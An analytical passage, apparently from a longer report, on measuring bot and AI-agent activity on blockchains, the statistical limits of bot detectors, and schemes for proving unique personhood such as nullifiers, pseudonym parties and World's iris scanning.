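Much better detectors have the same problem. Juvinski and colleagues began with 54,998,597 Ethereum wallets that had used either of two dollar-backed tokens, of which 363,887 (0.7 percent) were malicious or suspicious. They built a sample in which about half the wallets were suspicious, because a model trained on the natural proportions would have seen too few suspicious wallets to learn from. In their simplest test, sorting wallets into normal and suspicious, the best models scored above 0.999. They warn that this result shows how separable their constructed groups are, not how the models would perform on real traffic.

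The study also describes nine legitimate arbitrage bots that its best model wrongly flagged. The test set held about 1,600 legitimate wallets, so the false-positive rate was about 0.6 percent. At that rate, screening all 55 million wallets would produce about 307,000 false flags, and barely half of all flags would be right even if the model found every suspicious wallet. The nine errors are hard to reconcile with the study's main results, which show no legitimate wallet misclassified. But even with no errors on 1,600 legitimate wallets, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.2 percent, which would mean about 100,000 false flags.

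The term "false-positive rate" can mean either the share of innocent customers who are flagged or the share of alerts that are false. Juvinski and colleagues cite an estimate that rule-based monitoring in traditional finance has false-positive rates above 95 percent. This presumably means that more than 95 percent of alerts are false, since otherwise banks would be flagging nearly all of their innocent customers. Precision would then be below 5 percent, but the share of innocent customers flagged could still be tiny. Two detectors' false-positive rates can be compared only if their makers used the same definition.

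### Estimating how many accounts are bots

Somebody who wants to know what share of a token's holders are bots doesn't have to be right about each holder. If s is the true share, the detector flags sR of the accounts correctly and (1 − s)F of them wrongly, so the flagged share is sR + (1 − s)F. Solving for s gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

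If the forest flags 20 percent of 10,000 accounts, the estimated share of bots is (0.20 − 0.1185) / (0.77 − 0.1185) = 0.125, or 12.5 percent. With 1,250 bots and 8,750 humans, the forest would flag about 963 bots and 1,037 humans, which matches the 2,000 accounts flagged. More than half of the flags would be wrong, yet the estimated share would be right. An analyst could publish that share with some confidence but could not justify naming any particular account as a bot.

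Without the correction, the analyst would have reported 20 percent. A raw count of this detector's flags overstates the number of bots when they make up less than about 34 percent of accounts and understates it when they make up more. On the original sample, the detector flagged about 45 percent of accounts, although 51 percent were bots. Niedermayer and colleagues suggest that their approach could predict how many bots will transact in coming blocks, and perhaps measure automation over Ethereum's whole history. Either estimate would need this correction.

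A negative estimate can also show that the formula has failed. If the forest flagged only 10 percent of some group, the estimated share would be −3 percent, which is impossible. Chance could produce a result slightly below zero in a small group, but in a large one the same result would mean that the detector flags fewer innocent accounts than it did in testing, so the published rates don't apply.

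Uncertainty about those rates matters far more than the number of accounts examined. With 10,000 accounts, sampling error in the 12.5 percent estimate is only about 1.2 percentage points either way. But if the false-positive rate could be anywhere between 2.5 and 24 percent, the true share could be anything from zero to 24 percent, and examining a million more accounts would not narrow that range. A weak detector makes the estimate even less reliable. If recall is 40 percent and the false-positive rate is 30 percent, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

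The best remedy is to draw a few hundred accounts at random from the group, label them carefully, and measure the detector's error rates on them. The same labels can be used to estimate the group's share of AI agents without relying on the detector. Labelling is slow, and both estimates have all the weaknesses of hand labels.

### The claim that bots make 76 percent of stablecoin volume

Published figures for automated activity rarely include a recall or a false-positive rate, so readers cannot correct them in this way. They can still ask whether the publisher counted accounts or trading volume, which matters because a few accounts do most of the trading. Crystal Intelligence, a company that analyses ledger data, examined trading in stablecoins (tokens that track a currency, usually the dollar) on decentralized exchanges in June 2026. On Ethereum and compatible ledgers, about 7,200 addresses,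 0.17 percent of those that traded, accounted for 63 percent of the volume. The four million ordinary wallets, 94 percent of the total, accounted for 7 percent. If all the busiest addresses were bots, a publisher could correctly report either that bots are about a fifth of a percent of accounts or that they do most of the trading.

Stablecoin Insider's *Q1 2026 Stablecoin Report* (2026), a widely cited source, puts bots' share of stablecoin transaction volume, measured by money moved, at about 76 percent, up from 70 percent the quarter before. It gives no method for identifying the bots, and its figures are inconsistent. If bots accounted for 76 percent of the 28 trillion dollar total, about 6.7 trillion would remain without them. The report instead puts "real transfers", with bot activity removed, at more than 21.5 trillion, or 77 percent of the total. The 76 percent may have been mislabeled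 as the bots' share.

Analysts probably arrived at the number in the same way as earlier figures of this kind. In a report covered by crypto.news, the exchange CEX.IO attributed 70 percent of stablecoin volume in 2024 to bots by dividing the volume into "adjusted" and "unadjusted" and treating the unadjusted part as bot activity. Visa uses the same two categories on a public dashboard that it built with the data firm Allium Labs, and it publishes its rules.

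Visa's rules put these transfers in the unadjusted category:

- deposits to and withdrawals from centralized exchanges
- the creation and destruction of tokens by their issuers
- transfers by known bots and bridges
- transfers by any unlabelled address that has sent more than 1,000 transactions or more than 10 million dollars in 30 days.

Only some of the activity in the unadjusted category is automated. The category also includes a 500-dollar withdrawal that a person makes from an exchange by hand, and an 11-million-dollar payment that a company treasurer personally approves. But an unlabelled bot can send 33 transactions every day without crossing the limit, so a script that buys 200 dollars of bitcoin each Friday would probably count as organic. Visa also counts only the largest transfer within each transaction, so that complicated contract calls don't inflate the total.

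The results vary widely. Visa's method classed 149 billion of about 2.2 trillion dollars as organic payments in April 2024, which leaves 93 percent outside (Nicolle, 2024). *Making sense of stablecoins* (Sheffield, 2024), which Visa updated in July 2025, gives 817.5 billion of 3.9 trillion dollars for a 30-day period, which leaves 79 percent outside. Visa has adjusted the dashboard since its launch, so some of the difference may come from the method. CEX.IO's 70 percent covers the same year as the 93 percent, but not the same months.

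Visa has a commercial reason to use a strict filter, which makes stablecoins look like a small rival to card networks. However, it also offers cards linked to stablecoins, so it gains something from their growth. Sheffield, its head of crypto, acknowledges that market making and arbitrage are vital to decentralized finance, but he wants to isolate transfers that resemble payments by consumers and businesses, which is Visa's own business. Nick van Eck, a co-founder of the stablecoin company Agora, told DL News that Visa's method overlooks significant legitimate activity, but he has an interest in larger stablecoin totals.

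If the 76 percent comes from a filter like Visa's, it means about three-quarters of the money moved in ways that don't look like ordinary payments. The figure doesn't measure how many accounts are bots, so it can't serve as a base rate for judging a flag on one account.

### The claim that agents make 19 percent of on-chain activity

DWF Labs' *Will Agents take over DeFi?* (2026) opens by stating that agentic activity makes up an estimated 19 percent of all activity recorded on blockchains. Later, it applies the same figure to "automated and agentic activity", which would include every script and arbitrage bot. DWF Labs, a crypto trading and investment firm, attributes the figure to unnamed "reports" and gives no method. Two sentences later, it adds that bots generate over 76 percent of stablecoin transfer volume. Both figures could be right only if they count different things.

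The 19 percent probably began as a different measure, the share of active wallets that used AI applications. *In-depth Exploration of AI Agents* (Gherghelas, 2025), written for DappRadar, a site that tracks the use of ledger-based applications, reports that about 4.5 million wallets a day used applications DappRadar classed as AI in June 2025, or 19 percent of the active wallets it tracked. It also reports that people had launched 17,124 agents on one platform, Virtuals Protocol. DWF Labs gives its 19 percent alongside "over 17,000 agents launched", so it very likely took both numbers from this report or from someone who had repeated it.

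A wallet that used an AI application may belong to a person who opened a chatbot or played a game with an AI character, rather than to an AI agent. Gherghelas notes that not all of the applications on the leading ledgers deploy agents, and she describes agents as extending what users can do rather than replacing them. The count also leaves out agents that trade through ordinary exchange contracts, because no AI application is involved. The figure could therefore greatly overstate or understate agent activity, and it was already ten months old when DWF Labs presented it as current.

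Both companies benefit from the impression that agents are spreading quickly. DappRadar depended on interest in the applications it tracked, and DWF Labs trades and invests in the market it was describing. The share of wallets that used AI applications became the share of automated and agentic activity, and then the share of agentic activity. Each change made the claim more striking without either company having to invent anything.

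### Two ways of counting high-frequency traders

Stock market regulators faced the same problem earlier and handled it more openly. High-frequency trading uses software to place and cancel orders at great speed. In 2014, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a European Union regulator, measured its share of trading in 100 stocks from nine countries during May 2013. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Report Looks Into Extent Of HFT Activity In EU Equity Markets* (2014) reports two figures, 24 percent and 43 percent of the value traded.

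*High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and Aparicio Roqueiro, 2014) gives two estimates of the share of trading that is high-frequency. The lower estimate, 24 percent, counts the trading of firms whose primary business is high-frequency trading. The paper treats it as a lower bound because it misses the high-frequency trading that investment banks do alongside their other business. The higher estimate, 43 percent, classifies firms by how long their orders last. The paper considers it likely to be an upper bound, presumably because some slower traders also cancel orders quickly. This second method can also class the same bank as a high-frequency trader in one stock and not in another.

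The choice of unit made an even larger difference. Finextra reported an earlier ESMA estimate, from a sample of the same size, that high-frequency traders accounted for 22 percent of the value traded but 60 percent of the orders. According to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*, the later study's figure for orders could be as high as three-quarters. High-frequency traders could therefore be accurately described as a quarter of the market or three-quarters of it, depending on the unit.

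Anyone estimating the share of AI agents on a ledger could likewise publish two figures, one for accounts registered or labelled as agents and one for accounts that behave like them. The range would be harder to interpret than ESMA's, because stock-market firms have known names and lines of business, whereas nobody has to register an agent on a ledger. The count of declared agents would not be a true lower bound, because a person can falsely register an account as an agent. The behavioral count would include ordinary scripts and miss an agent that trades once a week, so it might be an upper bound, but only for agents that act often.

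### How far imitation can defeat a detector

The discussion so far assumes that bots don't change, but an operator who learns what a detector looks for can change the bot. The best any detector can do then depends on how closely the bots' behavior matches people's. Total variation distance (TV) measures the mismatch. It is the largest difference, across all sets of behaviors, between the probability that a bot's behavior falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It ranges from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups whose behaviors never overlap.

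Suppose that on any given night, 90 percent of people's accounts go seven hours without a transaction, and operators have adjusted their bots so that 70 percent do the same. If a detector can observe only this, the total variation distance (TV) between people and bots is 0.2. Flagging every account without such a pause would catch 30 percent of the bots and wrongly flag 10 percent of the people, a difference of 0.2.

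Whatever rule a detector uses, its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV), because the histories it flags are themselves a set of behaviors. With a TV of 0.20, a detector allowed to flag only 1 percent of people can catch at most 21 percent of the bots.

This also limits the AUC, which is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. The curve has to stay below a line that starts at a recall of TV, rises until recall reaches 1, and then stays flat. The sloping part covers an area of (1 − TV)(1 + TV) / 2 and the flat part an area of TV. Adding them gives

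AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A real detector may fall short of the limit, and the one-night test above reaches only 0.60.

Sadasivan and colleagues proved this bound in 2023 for detectors of AI-written text, but the mathematics applies to any two groups, including human and AI accounts. Their reason for expecting TV to shrink applies less easily to accounts. Developers train language models on human writing, so better models naturally produce text that is closer to it. A trading bot gets no closer to human behavior by becoming better at trading, and may well get further from it, so its operator has to choose to make it imitate people.

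The bound also applies only to the evidence the detector has. If an exchange adds its records of mouse movements, or an analyst adds the account's source of funds, the two groups may differ more, which would raise the bound. It covers only detectors that judge one account at a time. A detector that compares accounts might still catch fifty bots that each look perfectly human if their operator runs them in sync. The bound also treats people as a single group with stable habits, although day traders and savers behave very differently.

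The limit still allows accurate detection of existing bots. The forest's recall exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.65, so, ignoring sampling error, TV in that sample was at least about 0.65 and the limit on AUC was at least 0.94. But many of the bots were exchange accounts, whose operators had no reason to hide them.

### Long histories and the price of disguise

A longer record makes small differences easier to see. Over 30 nights, the same people's accounts would miss the seven-hour pause on about 3 nights and the bots on about 9. If each night is independent of the others, a detector that flagged every account with six or more misses would catch 92 percent of the bots and wrongly flag 7 percent of the people. With only one night of data, the detector caught 30 percent of the bots and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the people.

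An account's behavior on one night is not independent of its behavior on other nights. Someone who works night shifts may miss the overnight pause every night, and more data would only increase the detector's confidence in the wrong result. A bot's operator can also make detection harder by further narrowing the nightly difference between the bot and people, or by replacing accounts before they build up much history. If the bot's behavior matched people's exactly, no amount of history would be enough to tell them apart.

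Matching human behavior exactly can cost a bot money, however. Price differences between exchanges may last only until the next block, so an arbitrage bot that reacts at human speed would lose the trade to a faster one. If opportunities come evenly through the day, a bot that stops for eight hours every night gives up a third of them. A bot that accepts its wallet's suggested fee, as most people do, would lose some of the remaining trades to rivals that pay more.

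Bot operators can also avoid detection by splitting the work between accounts. Some Solana arbitrage bots average about 117,500 transactions a day, or more than 3.5 million in 30 days. To stay within a limit like Visa's of 1,000 transactions per account in 30 days, the operator of one such bot would need over 3,500 accounts. Each account would need money for fees, and tracing that money could show that the accounts are connected.

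These costs fall mainly on bots that earn money through speed or volume. An account that exists to collect an airdrop or cast a vote may need only a few transactions a month, and its operator loses almost nothing by spacing them out. An AI agent that reviews a portfolio every few hours could also pause overnight without missing much. Detectors should therefore be most reliable against trading bots and least reliable against accounts that are useful only if they look like separate people. The noise test on Sybil accounts doesn't show how large this difference is, because it didn't measure what the disguises would cost an operator.

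### Setting the threshold by the harm of each error

Most detectors give each account a score, and whoever runs the detector sets the threshold above which an account is flagged. Raising the threshold means fewer humans are flagged by mistake, but more bots get through. Where to set it depends on what happens to flagged accounts.

Let H be the harm of acting against an innocent account and B the harm avoided by acting against a real bot. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability that the account is a bot exceeds H / (H + B). The ratios in this table are illustrative, and the last column assumes a base rate of 5 percent and a recall of 77 percent.

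| Action | H compared with B | Probability needed | Highest tolerable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | 19 times as large | 95 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Withholding a reward | Equal | 50 percent | 4 percent |
| Opening an inquiry | One-ninth as large | 10 percent | 36 percent |

A flag from the forest, which has a false-positive rate of about 12 percent, would justify only an inquiry. In practice, lowering the false-positive rate also lowers recall, so the limits in the first two rows would be even tighter. If half of all flags are correct, flags on accounts that barely crossed the threshold are probably correct less often.

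A fair starting point for a reward is to treat both errors as equally harmful, since wrongly denying a person 100 dollars and wrongly paying a bot 100 dollars misplace the same sum. But an innocent user bears the full loss from a wrong denial, while everyone else in the airdrop shares the cost of a wrong payment. A project that gives more weight to concentrated losses should require more than a 50 percent probability that an account is a bot before denying it the reward.

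The people who choose the threshold often don't bear the harm of both errors. Juvinski and colleagues argue that in anti-money-laundering work, missing a criminal wallet is far worse than a false alarm, because criminal money keeps moving and the institution may face penalties. That is true for the institution if a false alarm takes up an hour of an employee's time, but much less clear if the response is to freeze the wallet. The companies behind the two largest dollar tokens can freeze wallets, and together they have frozen more than 5 billion dollars. Juvinski and colleagues present their model as a way to choose which wallets a compliance officer should examine, which puts it in the bottom row of the table.

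Investigators can then gather a different kind of evidence. Suppose a flag has raised the probability that an account is a bot from 5 to 25 percent. A second check catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people. If it also flags the account, the probability rises to 86 percent, which is enough to justify withholding a reward but not closing the account.

Combining two checks works only if they make their mistakes independently. The nine legitimate wallets that Juvinski and colleagues' model flagged were all arbitrage bots that moved large sums quickly, as money launderers do. Another model that looked at transfer speed and size would probably flag them again, so asking their owners where the money came from would be a better second check.

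## Asking for proof of a unique person

Instead of running another detector, a project can ask each participant to prove that a living person is behind the account and has not already taken part through another one. This proof does not show whether the account is automated, because someone who passes can connect a trading script to it afterward.

In a typical scheme, an issuer checks each applicant and gives a personhood credential to those who pass. The credential is a digital token that they can use with many services. "Personhood" here means only being human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses the same word for a bundle of rights and duties that a society might confer on an AI system.

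### What the proof must show

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements for such a scheme:

- Credential limit: an issuer gives each person at most one credential, so it needs an effective way to recognise somebody who has already enrolled. Credentials also expire or require a regular repeat check, so that a stolen or borrowed one doesn't work forever.
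- Unlinkable use: the holder has a different pseudonym at each service. Neither the issuer nor the services can follow the holder from one service to another, even if they pool their records.

A service learns only that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that nobody has used it there before. It often does not need the visitor's name. For example, a forum that bans somebody for abuse can refuse the same credential next time without finding out who the person is. National identity schemes, by contrast, are often meant to identify people. Estonia's ID card lets citizens sign contracts online, so it has to show which citizen signed.

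The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single organisation decides who can take part, and they accept that one person may then hold several credentials. If a forum recognises five issuers, one person could open five accounts but not five thousand. That works well for a forum fighting spam, but not for an airdrop that promises everybody an equal share, since a person with all five credentials would collect five shares. The airdrop could recognise only one issuer, but it would then exclude anyone whom that issuer can't or won't enrol.

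The paper argues that credentials should outlast puzzles and behavioral filters because AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. Enrolment therefore depends on an event in the physical world, which may have happened years earlier, such as when the person applied for a passport. This argument is sound for software acting alone, but it does not cover a person who enrols honestly and then sells the credential or lends it to an agent.

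### One secret, a different name on every site

Unlinkable use sounds incompatible with a limit of one account per person, because a site has to recognise a returning visitor whom it cannot identify. Cryptographers reconcile the two with a number called a nullifier, in five steps:

1. At enrolment, the person's phone picks a long random number, the secret. It sends the issuer a commitment, which is a scrambled version of the secret that nobody can feasibly unscramble.
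2. The issuer checks the person and adds the commitment to a public list.
3. When the person signs up at a site, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to calculate the nullifier. The same secret and name always give the same result.
4. The phone sends the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the phone knows a secret whose commitment is on the list, and that it calculated the nullifier from that secret and this site's name.
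5. The site checks the proof and refuses the sign-up if it has already stored that nullifier.

As an example with small numbers, suppose each site has a public number, 5 for a forum and 7 for an airdrop. To get the nullifier, the phone raises the site's number to the power of the user's secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. If Ana's secret is 7, the phone computes 5⁷ = 78,125 for the forum, and her nullifier there is the remainder, 17.

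| Person | Secret | Nullifier at the forum | Nullifier at the airdrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 17 | 5 |
| Ben | 10 | 9 | 13 |

If Ana tries to join the forum twice, her phone produces 17 both times and the forum turns her away. If the two sites compare their lists, the forum has 17 and 9 and the airdrop has 5 and 13, but the lists don't show which numbers belong to the same person. In this toy version, anybody could find the match by trying all 22 possible secrets. Real secrets have far too many possible values for that, and many schemes use a different scrambling function instead of powers and remainders.

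To allow three accounts per person, a site can add a counter to the nullifier calculation and require proof that the counter is 1, 2 or 3. Each person then has three nullifiers there, which the site cannot link to each other.

Nullifiers hide only the link that the credential itself would create. Two sites can still match a visitor who gives both the same email address, and websites can sometimes recognise a browser from its settings. The secret also needs protection, because anyone who steals it can calculate the owner's nullifier for every site and look for it in each site's list. If the owner loses the secret and the issuer simply registers a new one, all their nullifiers change and they appear new to every site.

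### Meeting at the same moment

The cryptography prevents one credential from opening two accounts at a site, but the issuer has to make sure nobody obtains two credentials. The schemes differ mainly in how the issuer does this.

Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed pseudonym parties in 2008. An organiser announces a time and several meeting places, and the doors close everywhere at that time. Each person inside receives one token on the way out, usually by presenting a code for someone to scan. A person can't be in two halls at once, so nobody has to show a document or give a name.

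This meets Douceur's condition that everybody takes the test at the same moment, which most online tests fail. It needs no special equipment because a person can only be in one place at a time, and AI does not weaken the check.

The main objection is that some people can't attend. Those who are ill, caring for a child or at work that afternoon get no token, and because tokens have to expire, the next party excludes some of them again. A worldwide party would fall in the middle of the night for some people. Someone also has to check the organisers, since one with 40 attendees could hand out 60 tokens. Encointer, a project for local digital currencies, spreads participants over small simultaneous meetings where they confirm one another's presence. This reduces reliance on any single organiser, but a small group of friends could still lie for each other, which is presumably why Encointer assigns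 people to groups at random.

### Vouching through social ties

Vouching schemes rely on real people knowing each other. In BrightID, participants connect with people they know, and software examines the resulting network for accounts that look like fakes created by one operator. The operator can freely connect the fake accounts to each other, but must persuade real people to connect to them.

One common way to detect invented accounts is to start from a user known to be real, follow connections at random for a few steps, and see where the walk ends. Suppose 10,000 real users have 20 connections each, and an operator with 1,000 invented accounts has tricked ten of the users into connecting. Those ten links are among about 200,000 that a walk could follow from a real user, so each step has a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching an invented account. After ten steps, the chance is still only 1 in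 2,000, so the software assigns the invented accounts very little trust.

The method depends on how carefully people accept requests. If 2,000 users had each accepted one request from a stranger, each step would cross over about 1 percent of the time, and nearly 10 percent of ten-step walks would do so. The method also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because a person whose friends don't use the scheme has few connections to the rest of the network, much like an invented account.

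An applicant to Proof of Humanity submits a photo, a short video and a deposit, and somebody already on the register vouches for them. Anyone can then challenge the entry, for example because the same person appears twice, and jurors recruited through the ledger decide the dispute. A successful challenger collects the deposit, which gives strangers a reason to look for duplicates.

The register also displays its members' faces publicly, so their use of it is far from unlinkable, and it relies on jurors being able to judge videos. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could create realistic videos of people who do not exist. That year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred 25.6 million dollars after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. If deepfakes can fool someone who works with the people being imitated, jurors have little chance of spotting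 a fake video of a stranger.

### Scanning irises

World ID is the best-known scheme based on the body. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes the project behind it, World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded under the name Worldcoin. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, makes the Orb, a metal sphere containing cameras. Enrolment works like this:

1. The Orb photographs the person's face and irises and checks that a live person is present.
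2. Software turns each iris image into an iris code. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) gives its length as 12,800 bits, with a mask marking the bits that are unusable, for instance because an eyelash was in the way.
3. A server compares the new code with every code already enrolled. It repeats this for 31 slightly rotated versions in case the person's head was tilted.
4. If no stored code is too similar, the server adds the new one and the person receives a World ID.

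The Hamming distance between two codes is the share of usable bits that differ. Unrelated codes differ in about half their bits, like two series of coin tosses. For two images of the same eye, WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter of World's white paper, gives typical distances of 0.08 when they are taken in the same session and 0.2 when they are taken weeks apart. The threshold for declaring a match lies between 0.30 and 0.38.

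After enrolment, people don't use their iris to sign up to sites. According to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, the issuer stores iris codes separately from wallet addresses and uses anonymous proofs to check whether someone has already claimed the project's tokens. A holder proves that they are on the list of verified people without revealing which entry is theirs.

The main objection to the scheme concerns its iris codes. Media reports have often described them as "hashed", but Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* disputes the implication that they are harmless. A hash function turns data into a short string that changes completely if the input changes at all. Two scans of one eye are never identical, so their hashes could not reveal that someone had signed up twice. The system needs codes that stay similar from scan to scan, and such a code can identify the person for life.

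Tools for Humanity responds that the Orb deletes its images and that the company splits the codes into fragments. For example, to hide the number 7, one computer could store 52 and another 55. These add up to 107, and only the last two digits count. Nobody can learn anything about the 7 from either number alone, but the computers can jointly calculate how far apart two codes are without reassembling them. The protection fails if the holders of the fragments combine them.

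Cryptography Engineering's *Some rough impressions of Worldcoin* (2023) stresses World's claim that it uses iris codes only to spot duplicates at enrolment. If that is true, an attacker could mostly only defraud the project. Users would be in much more danger if their irises also unlocked their money.

Regulators have mostly objected to how World obtained consent. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because the offer of tokens had induced people to consent. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order that October, calling the tokens "undue influence". Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had a different objection, and ordered World to stop scanning in 2024 because it considered the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

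### The arithmetic of a duplicate check

Let f be the false-match rate, the probability that the scheme mistakes two different people for the same person. With N people enrolled, a newcomer has to survive N comparisons, so the probability of a wrongful refusal is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or about N × f while that product is small.

If N people have enrolled and f is the chance that a newcomer falsely matches any one of them, the scheme wrongly refuses about N × f of newcomers. With 20 million enrolled and f at one in a billion, that is 2 percent. This rate rises with every enrolment, whereas a bot detector's false-positive rate doesn't depend on how many accounts it has examined. The total number of people wrongly refused is about N² × f / 2, or 200,000 by the time 20 million have joined.

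A face is not distinctive enough to prove that someone is a unique person. Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, takes one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good standard for face recognition. At that rate, comparing everyone in a group of just 38 people with one another is more likely than not to produce a false match. Face recognition also can't tell apart identical twins, who make up about 1 percent of people, though their iris codes differ as much as those of strangers.

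Using two eyes helps a great deal. Early in the project, World cautiously assumed a false-match rate of one in a million for a single eye and a 0.5 percent chance of failing to recognise an eye it had seen before. At those rates, the effect of using two eyes depends on whether one or both must match before the scheme declares a duplicate.

| Rule | Newcomers wrongly refused, 18 million enrolled | Repeat enrolments missed |
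|---|---|---|
| A match on either eye is enough | Practically all | 0.0025 percent |
| Both eyes must match | About 1 in 55,000 | 1 percent |

WorldDAO concludes that only the second rule can work for billions of people. The rule's weakness is that someone seeking a second credential needs to spoil the match for only one eye, for example with a patterned contact lens. The scheme therefore relies on the Orb to detect such tricks.

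World claims a false-match rate of one in 40 trillion. The table compares this with the rate in the 2 percent example and with a rate implied by a test at NIST, the US standards agency. The best algorithm in that test compared both of a person's eyes with those of 160,000 enrolled people. It wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 people who weren't enrolled and missed about 1 in 150 who were. Assuming that false matches grow in proportion to the number enrolled, this implies a false-match rate of 0.001 / 160,000, or one in 160 million.

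| False-match rate | Chance of refusal, 18 million enrolled | People refused so far | Chance of refusal, 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 160 million | 11 percent | About 980,000 | 99.8 percent |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.8 percent | About 160,000 | 63 percent |
| 1 in 40 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million | About 4 | 1 in 40,000 |

The technology can perform better than the first row shows. According to Daugman, a stricter threshold can reduce false matches by a factor of 10,000 or more while less than doubling the number of missed duplicates.

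World's own test provides little support for the bottom row. It found no errors in 2.5 million pairs of images, but the images came from only 303 people, who form 45,753 different pairs. A test that small could easily miss a false-match rate of one in a million, and at that rate a system with 18 million people enrolled would refuse nearly every new applicant.

The claimed figure probably comes from a statistical model. WorldDAO puts the chance that two different eyes have a distance below 0.38 at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and squaring that gives one in 39 trillion. Squaring is reasonable if both eyes must match, because a person's two irises are almost independent.

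The single-eye figure is harder to accept without a larger test. Neighbouring bits in an iris code tend to agree, so the 2,048-bit codes that Daugman studied contain only about 245 independent bits. The spread of distances that WorldDAO describes implies more than 1,000. If World's codes were no more varied than Daugman's, even a threshold of 0.36 would give a false-match rate of about 1 in 24,000 for one eye and 1 in 576 million for both. At the two-eye rate, a scheme with 18 million people enrolled would wrongly refuse about 3 percent of newcomers. The Orb takes much sharper pictures than ordinary iris cameras, which may account for some of the difference, and World may use a stricter threshold than 0.38.

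The errors would also fall unevenly across ethnic groups, because iris patterns vary less within some of them. A West African database was near the bottom of the range of variation that Daugman reports. At the same threshold, his capacity figures imply that a single-eye false match is about 58 times as likely between two people at the bottom of the range as between two at the top.

Such tiny false-match rates are hard to test partly because some people enroll more than once, which is the problem the schemes are meant to solve. Some apparent false matches in early iris databases were correct, because paid student volunteers had changed their names and enrolled again. One later test avoided this by making 1.2 trillion comparisons between people from two widely separated populations, and its results agreed closely with Daugman's predictions. World could run a similar test by comparing codes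 collected on different continents.

### Passport chips and state wallets

Governments have already checked the identity of most adults in many countries, and a personhood scheme can reuse that work. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's name, date of birth, photo and passport number, along with the issuing state's digital signature. A phone can read the chip and check the signature. An app such as ZKPassport then gives a site a zero-knowledge proof that the phone has read data signed by a real state, without revealing the data.

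In the simplest design, the app calculates the nullifier from the passport data and the site's name. If the state has kept a copy of that data, it can calculate the same nullifier for every citizen. When the nullifiers are published on a public ledger, the state can then look up who signed up without the site's help, so the design fails the requirement of unlinkable use. A scheme can limit the damage by using the passport only once, to register a random secret, and calculating all later nullifiers from that secret. The state could then discover at most that a citizen had registered.

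A passport is also imperfect proof that someone is a unique person. Some people have two nationalities and two passports, and renewing a passport changes its number. A scheme could use only the name and date of birth, which usually stay the same, but it would then refuse the second of two people called Maria Garcia who were born on the same day. The chip proves that the document is genuine, not that the person scanning it is its owner, so one person could scan their whole family's passports. An app could require a matching selfie, but AI can fake that too, and people without passports would still be excluded.

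State wallets work in a similar way, except that the state puts a signed credential directly on a citizen's phone. Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could offer a personhood credential to everyone with a tax number, and they cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant example. An ordinary signed document carries the same signature wherever its owner shows it, so sites could use the signature to match their visitors. The wallet therefore needs zero-knowledge proofs or a supply of single-use copies. Adler and colleagues also warn that a government might force services to hand over their records, so the design must keep users unlinkable even then.

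World has moved in the same direction. In 2024, it launched a trial that let people add passports as credentials (Biometric Update, *We need more orbs lots more orbs*). In September 2026, it released an open-source toolkit for making zero-knowledge identity proofs on phones, which can be used for age checks, among other things (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*).

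### Adding up weak signs

Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, lets participants connect evidence such as an old email account, a social media profile, a transaction history or a credential from another scheme. It does not require an iris scan or a government document. Each item earns a weighted "stamp", the service adds up the weights, and each project sets the score that participants need. To limit duplication, each piece of evidence counts toward only one passport at a time.

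Scoring people on the accounts they hold is convenient and lets them choose what they disclose. But the total score shows more about what it costs to get the accounts than about whether the holder is a unique person. Adler and colleagues point out that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys aren't scarce enough to show that two holders are different people. If an operator could buy enough aged accounts to reach the required score for 30 dollars, it would still have been worthwhile in the Hop airdrop, where some Sybil accounts stood to receive about 131 dollars each.

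Raising the required score increases the operator's costs, but it also excludes honest people who have few online accounts. An elderly person with one email address may score lower than each account in a well-prepared farm. Adding more stamps helps less than it seems to when the same accounts usually have all of them. Somebody who prepares accounts for airdrops will give each one an email address, a social profile and a transaction history, so all three stamps may take only an afternoon to collect.

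### Tests meant to stop machines

Timed tests require people to do something that machines supposedly cannot. CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and picture puzzles on websites, were an early version. AI systems can now solve them, and even before that, bots could send them to paid workers for a fraction of a cent each. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would show only that some person was present once, not that the person had no other account.

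Idena, a ledger launched in 2019, also tries to test for uniqueness. Participants make puzzles in which one arrangement of four pictures tells a sensible story and another doesn't. At a set time, everyone solves a batch of other people's puzzles within a couple of minutes, and those who pass keep their status until the next round. This is an online pseudonym party in which people solve puzzles instead of attending in person. A person has time for about one account, but an AI system could take the test for hundreds at once, so the scheme works only if the puzzles are hard for machines.

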